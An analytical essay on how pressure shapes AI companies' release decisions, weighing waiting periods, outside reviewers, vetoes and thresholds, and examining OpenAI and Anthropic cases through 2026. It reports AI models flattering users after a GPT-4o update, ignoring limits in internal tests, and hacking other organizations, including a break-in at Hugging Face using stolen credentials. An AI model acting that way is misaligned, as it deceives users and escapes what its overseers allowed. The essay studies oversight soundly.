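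Unlike participants in the other experiment, Oechssler's had already given an answer before the wait began. People tend to stick to what they have said, as the Amsterdam employees did to a small extent with their snacks, so a company should probably start the wait before anyone states a position. Most of those who rejected cash may instead never have been in a hot state, and simply thought that an unfair offer deserved a refusal. Under the third test of a hot-state error, a judgment that survives a night's sleep is less likely to be such an error.

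Waiting can also improve the decisions of people who aren't upset. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, asked online workers to divide a set of tasks between two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them in total. People chose to do everything in the first period 46% of the time when they decided right after learning the terms, and 73% of the time when they had to wait an hour first.

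Another group also waited an hour but learned the terms only at the end. They chose about the same as people who had not waited, so the improvement did not come from the passage of time. In a laboratory version, people who had waited did no better on a surprise test of careful thinking. Imas and colleagues conclude that waiting helps because people think about the particular choice they face.

A company that wants this benefit should therefore give executives the full test report at the start of the wait. If they spend two days on other business and then open the report an hour before the meeting, they won't have used the delay to think about the results.

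The researchers tested the idea again at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for a bag of flour, and its value rose by one bag for each day they kept it, up to five bags. Of the customers who could use the coupon on the day they got it, 25% redeemed it at the first opportunity, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day first. The store was a more realistic setting, but the researchers could not rule out every other explanation for the difference.

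People who buy guns in a crisis are in a far more intense state than people making decisions about flour. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods for gun purchases reduce firearm suicides. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that waiting periods also reduce gun homicides by as much as 17%, but according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, the evidence on homicides is limited. These laws prevent the buyer from getting the gun during the wait. A company's waiting period likewise has to prevent the release, and a policy that only advises executives to wait may do much less.

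### Why waiting does little against a deadline

How much waiting helps depends on how much of the pressure fades. Take the earlier example in which a delay is worth 7, and its cost feels like 2 to calm people and 10 under pressure. Suppose that $F$ of the extra 8 fades, halving every day, while $L$ lasts until the launch. After $t$ days of waiting, the cost of a delay feels like

$$c(t) = 2 + L + F \cdot 2^{-t}.$$

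If all of it fades, the cost feels like 6 after one day, which is less than 7, so the company delays the release. If half fades, the cost feels like 8 after one day and 7 after two, so the company needs a third day before it prefers to delay. If 5 or more of the 8 points last until the launch, the cost never falls below 7, and waiting doesn't change the decision.

Alarm at a rival's announcement may fade over a weekend, but the announced launch date, the bonus that depends on it and the risk of losing customers will remain. The pressure may grow as the date gets closer, so people may decide under more strain than if they hadn't waited. The company could postpone the launch by the length of the wait, but this may only move the pressure to the new date.

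Sah points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that people may make fewer mistakes if they take longer over a decision, but the decision may then be worth less. A company that finds a flaw in a model already on the market, for example, should not wait three days to restrict it. A waiting period does the least harm when the company schedules it from the start. If the company adds one in launch week, tired people will see it as one more delay.

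In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), members of the public could cap how much risk someone else took. They set the cap no differently when that person had a day to decide than when the decision was immediate. People may therefore not see waiting as a replacement for limits, though a survey can't establish whether they are right. A board that introduces a waiting period may be tempted to relax its other limits, assuming that people who have had time to think need fewer rules.

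### A reviewer who doesn't carry the launch target

A reviewer from outside the launch team is less likely to share its exhaustion or its fear of missing the date. The best evidence that such a reviewer helps concerns products that fail after they go on sale. In experiments by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), reported in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, senior executives tended strongly to stay with failing products. The researchers then tried five decision aids. Better information did little. Bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop was one of the two most effective aids, but no aid removed the bias completely.

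*The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) studied American business students, many with years of work experience. Some of them approved the launch of a car part and then learned that its market share had fallen below expectations, and 67% of this group wanted to continue. Among students who learned that somebody else had approved the launch, only 35% did. In a second experiment with a worse market share, the figures were 60% and 25%.

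These large differences support Saunders's idea that builders have trouble judging their own system. They are weaker evidence about hot states, because the students decided at their own pace in a classroom and lost nothing if the product failed. The new deciders also didn't have to work with the people whose product they might stop.

Schmidt and Calantone, in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, suggest that the excitement a very innovative product creates in a company also makes it harder for managers to stop. If they are right, a reviewer from outside the team would be especially useful for the most novel models.

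But the more novel the model, the fewer outsiders are qualified to review it. Motorola similarly gives up expertise when it excludes experienced people from its evaluation teams. Outsiders also need time to understand the system, and may have to ask the launch team what a test result means. They would then get the same softened reports as the executive in the earlier example. To avoid this, reviewers need the raw results and should be able to question the testers directly. A second review after the rush, like the one proposed for drugs approved in December, would give them more time.

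### Writing down what you expect to do

Before the test result arrives, everyone involved in the decision could write down what they would do if the result were good, bad or ambiguous. They could also predict how painful a delay will feel in launch week. This written record prevents people from believing afterwards that they had always intended to ship, though it doesn't make anyone calmer.

It also lets a company measure its own projection bias. In the worked example, where the drafters felt a cost of 2, predicted 6 and later felt 10, it would find that $\alpha = (10 - 6)/(10 - 2) = 0.5$. Suppose that before the next launch they feel a cost of 3 and predict 7. The company can correct the prediction:

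$$\text{cost in launch week} = \frac{\text{prediction} - \alpha \times \text{present cost}}{1 - \alpha} = \frac{7 - 0.5 \times 3}{0.5} = 11.$$

The drafters would learn from this that the pressure will be much stronger than they expect. But it assumes that people can rate their feelings on a stable scale and that $\alpha$ stays the same between launches, and one or two launches give little evidence for either assumption.

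A forecast takes little effort, but it may not affect the decision much by itself. Boulding and colleagues had some executives write their own stopping rule at launch, but this did little to reduce the bias. A rule set for them in advance worked much better, almost as well as a new decision-maker. Perhaps the executives wrote lenient rules, or found it easier to reinterpret a rule they had written themselves. Either way, the result supports having someone outside the launch team set the threshold.

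*Waiting to Choose* also compares committing early with waiting. Some participants divided their tasks between two future work periods as soon as they learned the terms. If their only problem had been the temptation to put work off, this should have helped as much as waiting did, but it gave only 40% of the benefit. So a company that writes its rule in March may still gain from taking time to think in June, once it has a real result to consider.

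### Giving someone the power to stop a release

A veto lets a calm reviewer block a release without persuading the others. The main support for vetoes is the earlier calculation, in which three independent sign-offs reduced the effect of pressure.

That calculation does not account for whether people use the veto, and Blinder and Morgan's students rarely did when their group needed unanimity. A veto in a company is probably harder to use, because the holder's colleagues see the delay but not any disaster it prevents. Her job and pay should therefore not depend on the people she can overrule. She also needs to be outside the launch team's hot state, because otherwise the veto only adds another tired person to the decision.

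A veto blocks some good releases, and it can only make the company more cautious. If fear after an accident makes everyone too reluctant to ship, the veto holder can't correct that. A company could block fewer good releases by letting a veto expire after two weeks unless the holder renews it with written reasons. A passing fear should have faded by then.

### When the reviewer adopts the target

A company can follow every step of a procedure and still lose the protection it was supposed to provide. For example, many banks appointed chief risk officers around 2000, after regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking. Those banks' holdings of new, untested financial derivatives then rose sharply.

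Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, suggest two ways the risk officers contributed to this. First, the officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk, which made derivatives attractive. In an American Sociological Association release, Pernell says they "rebranded themselves" and reduced the financial cushions that protected the banks. They stayed within the limits but went right up to them. Second, other managers may have felt free to take more risks because the bank now had someone whose job was to watch for risk.

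The banks differed from companies in a launch week, and this could happen without anyone being frightened or excited. Banks that already planned to take more risk might also have been more likely to appoint a risk officer, which would make the officers look more harmful than they were. But both mechanisms could easily occur at an AI company. Suppose that a new safety reviewer stops 40% of the unsafe releases that reach her, but product teams become less careful and send her twice as many. The company then ships 20% more unsafe models than it did without her.

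*Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes different ways banks' risk officers understood their role as "business partners". Some wanted to be an influential expert voice in major decisions, while others tried to combine risk management with performance management. The second role could make a reviewer responsible for the results she is supposed to question. A company can check for this by asking what would happen to the reviewer's bonus if she delayed the launch by a month.

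### When people reinterpret the test

Many companies divide product development into stages, with a "gate" after each stage where managers can stop the project. Schmidt (1996) writes in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* that companies often carry projects through these reviews even when the projections are ominous. *Stage-Gate Escalation*, a study of the phone maker Sony Ericsson, helps explain why. Early on, too much was uncertain for anyone to easily show that a project's business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then the focus on finishing discouraged people from updating the business case.

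The review gates remained in place, but managers could hold every review on time and still approve a forecast that no longer reflected what the company knew. An AI company could do the same by running its dangerous-capability tests early and never repeating them on the final version of the model, leaving an ambiguous result unresolved because nobody wanted a clearer answer.

A clear threshold makes a result harder to ignore, but it can also make a result just below it look less bad. Liang told some of his students that a car part with a 23.75% market share needed at least 25%. Among those who had not approved the launch themselves, 69% chose to continue, compared with 35% of those who saw the same figures without a threshold. The students given the threshold also rated the part's performance as less bad and thought the goal was easier to reach.

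Liang's explanation is that the threshold becomes a goal in its own right, and people try harder when they are close to a goal. In the second experiment, the instructions said that the project should end if its share was below 10%. More than half of the students who were told the share was 9.5% still continued. The threshold also removed most of the advantage of bringing in someone new, because students who had approved the launch continued only slightly more often than newcomers.

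Each group in the first experiment had only about 30 students. In both experiments the result was close to the threshold, so Liang can't say what happens when a product misses it by a wide margin. That may be why his result differs from that of Boulding and colleagues. For a company, the risky case is a model that goes just over its limit, because people may focus on getting it back under the limit by the deadline instead of asking how dangerous it is. The policy should specify in advance what happens after a narrow failure.

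The threshold people apply may also differ from the written one. *Advocacy, performance, and threshold influences on decisions to terminate new product development* (Green and Welsh, 2003) treats ending a project as a process of advocacy in which people also apply performance thresholds that outsiders can't observe. If so, it may take a much worse result to stop a well-liked model than an unpopular one.

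*Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) lists "risk denial" among the reasons organizations fail to act on warnings. Its cases include the collapse of Barings Bank and Merck's withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx. Like Nokia's, these cases are well known because they ended badly, so they are weak evidence of what caused the failures.

### Exceptions and overrides

An exception can become routine without anyone deciding to change the rule. Suppose a company will not release a model if it helps more than 20% of volunteers to complete a task. One model scores 22%, and the company makes an exception because the result is close. The next scores 24%, and the company releases it too, because it is only two points worse than a model that has done no visible harm. By the fifth such exception, the company is releasing a model that scores 30%, which it would not have accepted at the start.

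The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The banks' shrinking cushions are a similar case, since each reduction was within the rules but left the banks less room for a mistake. A company can guard against gradual change by comparing each result with the original limit instead of the last exception. It should also count its exceptions. If it makes one at nearly every launch, either the limit is too strict or it no longer constrains the company's decisions.

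Executives can also overrule the people who are supposed to stop them. At Sony Ericsson, revising a business case downward drew extra attention to the project, which seemed to make the company less likely to stop it. Perhaps more senior people became involved, and some had reasons to rescue it. If so, a tester who raises an alarm could bring in the executives who most want to ship.

Overrides can make a strict procedure amplify pressure. With three independent sign-offs, the chance of approving the unsafe release in the ambiguous case rose from 2.7% in the quiet month to 9.1% in launch week. Suppose the chief executive can override a refusal, and does so 10% of the time in quiet months but 50% of the time in launch weeks. The chance of release then rises from 12% to 55%, an increase of about 42 points, compared with 15 for a single executive deciding alone.

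An override may be right, since the chief executive may know something the reviewers don't. But she should have to write down what it is before the release and send it to the board, which takes an hour if she has a good reason.

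## What AI developers' release decisions show

Outsiders rarely see what executives wrote before a release. They learn about AI developers' decisions mainly from employees who talk to reporters, the companies' own explanations, and a few legal filings. These sources often show what pressure a company was under and what it had promised, but seldom who made the decision or how anyone felt.

### One week of testing at OpenAI

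In July 2023 OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would test their models for safety before releasing them. The Washington Post reported a year later that OpenAI's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, which left the team testing for catastrophic risks about a week. Employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

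Of the public cases, this one seems to fit the argument for deciding in advance best, because it has an earlier promise, a fixed date and tired staff. But the strain fell mainly on the testers, and the choice of date caused the trouble. The leaders had chosen it earlier, and may have been calm when they did. The hurry also affected how much evidence the company had, which is different from making someone misread it.

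The case largely fails the three tests of a hot-state error. The launch date was irrelevant to whether the model was dangerous, but nobody measured anyone's state. The 2023 promise did not say how long testing would take, so it is hard to call it a failed forecast. A member of the testing team later said the company was rethinking how it ran such tests, but that person had not set the launch date.

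A year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had days for checks that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. Some testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week. If a passing state had caused the rush in 2024, the company should have allowed more time once that state passed. It seems to have allowed less, which suggests a lasting cause such as competition.

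OpenAI gave another explanation, that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This could be true, since a computer can repeat in an afternoon tests that took people weeks. However, it can only repeat tests that somebody has already thought of. Both newspapers also relied on anonymous sources, and employees who are satisfied with the testing have less reason to call a reporter.

### The update that felt slightly off

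On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who got the new version with those of everyone else. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test before the launch measured flattery specifically. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

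The favorable numbers should have carried little weight against this particular worry, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw of this kind, and that testers feel uneasy about half of the flawed updates and a tenth of the sound ones. Once they feel uneasy, the chance of a flaw is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 36\%.$$

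Suppose that users react well to 80% of sound updates and 90% of flawed, flattering ones. A good reaction then raises the chance of a flaw slightly, to about 38%. But someone who assumes that users would like only 20% of the flawed updates will conclude that the chance has fallen to 12%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a calm committee could overrule its testers just by misunderstanding what users' reactions measure.

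OpenAI does not mention fear, exhaustion or a deadline in its account. It describes something closer to the asymmetric decision schemes discussed earlier, in which one side wins because everyone accepts its kind of argument. People who had only an impression that the update was bad could not demonstrate it to colleagues who had numbers in its favor.

Between the release and the withdrawal, many people used the model and complained, so OpenAI knew much more on April 28 than it had on April 25. The quick reversal therefore isn't good evidence that the company's judgment had returned to normal. To apply the test properly, the company would have had to reconsider the original evidence without those complaints.

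The company promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. This changes which arguments can decide a release, and it should help whether or not the people deciding are calm. But testers will have vague misgivings about many updates, so somebody still has to judge which misgivings are serious enough to stop a launch.

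### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic pledged never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to The Next Web, the new policy commits the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

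The pressure Kaplan described had been building for years and was not going to end with any one launch. It left no calm period for comparison, so the research on hot states is of little help in understanding it. Anthropic dropped the pledge, so the pledge failed as a forecast of the company's behavior. But Karnofsky, at least, had foreseen the reason, because he had already accepted in 2024 that if-then commitments might lapse if a less careful competitor came close.

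Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the revision. He wrote that the old commitments had created pressure to find that models were below the thresholds. This could happen because an ambiguous result has several honest readings, and if one of them would force the company to stop, everybody has a reason to prefer the others. That reason is just as strong in a calm period as on the night before a launch.

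His account counts against the view that writing a rule early takes the pressure off a decision, because here the rule seems to have moved the pressure to the measurement. Although he was defending his employer, his account is more believable because it does the company little credit.

Dropping the pledge was a good answer only if the company still acts often enough on its more honest measurements. Suppose that under a strict pledge a company recognizes only half of its dangerous models as dangerous, but always pauses for those. Without the pledge it recognizes 90% of them, because finding a model dangerous no longer commits it to a pause. It then has to pause for at least 56% of those it recognizes to stop as many dangerous models as before.

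Some critics said Anthropic had abandoned an important experiment in whether a company can govern itself. Others thought no voluntary way of gathering information about risks would stop companies from racing, so the old policy had not been much protection either. One critic who wanted Anthropic to stop building more capable models still thought it would be strange to stop because of the pledge, since it would look as if the company had made a foolish promise by accident and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

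The company could also have kept the pledge and had someone outside the company judge whether a model was safe, if its own staff felt pressure to find that it was. This would be slow and expensive, and the outsider would depend on the company for access.

The revised policy relies partly on published goals, one of which is a good example of a written forecast. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set on February 19, 2026, to develop the company's own method for finding ways around the safeguards that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method was due by January 1, 2027, and had to be at least as good as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward program combined. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" in advance and declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early. Outsiders can compare this plan with its result, which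 they can seldom do for a release. But Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal does not commit it to holding back a model that fails the test.

### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and says the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

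The decision came after a summer in which several AI developers reported security incidents. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations during tests.

In April 2025 OpenAI went ahead despite its testers' doubts because the numbers were favorable, but in September 2026 it heeded its researchers' doubts. The company may have learned from the earlier mistake, but the cases also differ in other ways. In 2026 the researchers reportedly had test results and not just an impression, and the problem resembled one that had recently caused real damage. An error could also have been much more serious than a few days of flattery.

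Fear could still have played a part. If the same researchers had seen the same test results in June, before anyone knew about the Hugging Face incident, and had thought them acceptable, their later caution might reflect fear. But it might just as well reflect what they had learned about the consequences of such behavior, since the incident changed both their fear and their knowledge at once.

OpenAI's later handling of the model could help distinguish between these explanations. If it releases the model unchanged, without new evidence, and says the worry was exaggerated, that would be consistent with a judgment that changed back once the fear passed. A release after the company has fixed the problem would not be evidence either way about the state people were in when they shelved the model.

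### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back some of its work several times in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its closed testing environments. About 150 product engineers moved to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, and each reassigned team had to meet "exit criteria" for security. Stated criteria for ending a pause make it harder for people to decide they have waited long enough just because they are tired of waiting.

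Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced another set of measures on November 30. The company's shares had begun trading on the stock market eleven days earlier. The measures are easy to confuse:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |
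| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | To prevent misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its controls | To monitor and control the model better |
| Use of a new frontier model in research on more capable successors | 14 days after training | To stop the model from immediately speeding up work on the next one |

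Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Misuse classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

Only the pause in general release is a release decision in the sense used here. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the six weeks as a delay of the model's release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, say the delay applies to pretraining, as do Reuters and CNN. Starting training later will probably delay the release too, but the company did not promise that.

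Scripps News notes that Anthropic kept releasing updates to its most advanced models in the months before the announcement, so the release pause did not mean that the company had stopped selling new products.

### What the two-week wait covers

After Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule does not prevent the company from selling the model to the public on the first day, though in practice it would probably still be testing the model then.

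Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He recommends a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that safety work would be exempt from this wait. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from 2026, reports the same exemption for Anthropic's own 14-day wait.

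The rule slows down a process that could get out of control even if everyone were calm, so it has little in common with a cooling-off period for executives. The two-week delay may still help people notice a problem with a model before they use it to build another, but only if they spend that time looking.

The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends is easy to explain without a hot state. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes it to pressure from investors who want new models. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were 90 days, a 14-day wait would put at most about 16% of it at risk, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most or all of it. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. A law would slow every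 American company at once, so none would lose as much to the others. An executive could therefore calmly support a law requiring a long wait, yet choose a short one for his own company while no such law exists.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how far each measure would delay later milestones. The six-week pretraining delay, which featured in most of the headlines, had the smallest estimated effect. It would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days because other research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These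 estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on how well the model captures a process that has not happened yet.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". He was writing about competition, and he and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week delay can take away a sizable part of a company's lead without making the world much safer.

### Was November a hot state?

Anthropic made the decision before announcing it, so the announcement's timing, less than two weeks after an exciting and frightening stock-market debut, does not show that the company decided under pressure. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, already said that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. The blog's author is hostile to Anthropic but accepts that something probably did change, because a false statement in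 a prospectus carries legal risk.

The earlier date means that the excitement of the debut can't explain the delay, but it doesn't prove that anyone was calm, because the months before a listing are stressful too. After the debut, Amodei presented the delay differently. The prospectus had listed it among the risks to investors, while the essay offered it as an example of responsible behavior.

The delay also fits what Amodei had said beforehand. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. The decision would not have surprised readers of the essay, which counts against a hot-state error. But Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay was published, so the essay did not predict the company's actions very precisely.

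Anthropic could have delayed a model in November without abandoning the reasoning behind its February revision. In February, Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors so close. In November, Anthropic delayed a model on its own while competitors were still close, but it did not restore its old pledge. Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI. A company can refuse to bind itself and still choose to wait when it thinks waiting is worthwhile. If Anthropic believed in November that its lead was large enough to allow a delay, its February policy would have given reason to expect one.

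Anthropic also said it had new reasons. In September Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had advanced so fast since about the summer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic had also found its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. If all this is accurate, a calm person might have made the same decisions.

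### Cases with more than one explanation

Most of these decisions fit several explanations, and the table gives a rough judgment of each.

| Decision | Hot state | Lasting incentives | New information | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's week of testing, 2024 | Possible, mainly among testers | Likely | Little sign of it | Unlikely |
| Release of the GPT-4o update, 2025 | No sign of it | Possible | Misread more than missing | Unlikely |
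| Withdrawal of that update | Possible | Possible | Very likely | Likely |
| Anthropic's policy revision, February 2026 | Unlikely | Likely | Possible, about rivals | Unlikely |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Possible, as fear | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Anthropic's delays, November 2026 | Possible, as fear | Possible | Likely | Likely |

Incentives are particularly hard to rule out because they can favor caution as well as speed. Amodei says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, delaying a release can improve a company's recruiting and reputation, so a company that holds back may be doing so partly for commercial reasons.

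But restraint also set Anthropic back. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back one model, Mythos, from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of its lead. The share price doesn't show which effect was larger. Anthropic's shares rose about 10% on November 30, but an important stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy.

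It is hard to tell whether developers' decisions after the summer's incidents were responses to scrutiny or to new information. When a model breaks into another company, its developer learns more about the model but also comes under scrutiny from reporters and politicians. Decisions that outsiders can't see could help separate the two explanations, because a company that acts only because people are watching should be more careful with public releases than with internal use. Anthropic delayed the internal use of one model as well as the release of others, which is slight evidence of real concern. But it then disclosed all of these delays, so the internal delay also improved its reputation.

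Amodei says that Anthropic's delay in pretraining was not due to any incident, or to "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". This does not rule out a more general alarm after a summer in which several companies lost control of their models. Such alarm could last for months and would be at least partly justified, so it would resemble the competitive strain discussed earlier more than a craving or an attack of stage fright.

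None of the decisions clearly passes all three tests. The 2024 decision to allow a week for testing comes closest, because a launch date has no bearing on a model's safety and someone involved later regretted the process. But the people who chose the date never said publicly how they had felt or what they had expected, and the following year's reports fit lasting pressure better than a temporary hot state.

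### Who supplies the evidence

Almost everything known about these cases comes from people with an interest in how the cases look. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The same applies to the 14-day wait, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The blog reports finding no indication in the essay that anyone checks whether the company observes the wait.

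An outside evaluator who sat in on release meetings could at least record what people predicted and how they later judged the same evidence. Anthropic has given METR and others what Amodei calls "employee-like access". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), welcomes this but thinks companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, because Amodei does not explain how the company would find out.

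Companies also choose what to disclose and when. Google's model hacked three companies in May 2026, but Google reported it only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic found three cases of its own by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Other companies may have had similar incidents that nobody looked for.

Public information about releases makes hasty decisions look worse than they were and cautious ones look better. Suppose a company overrules its testers before 20 launches, and 18 of them go well. The public hears only about the other two and may conclude that overruling testers always ends badly. Companies readily announce delays, but nobody can see whether the delayed model would have done any harm.
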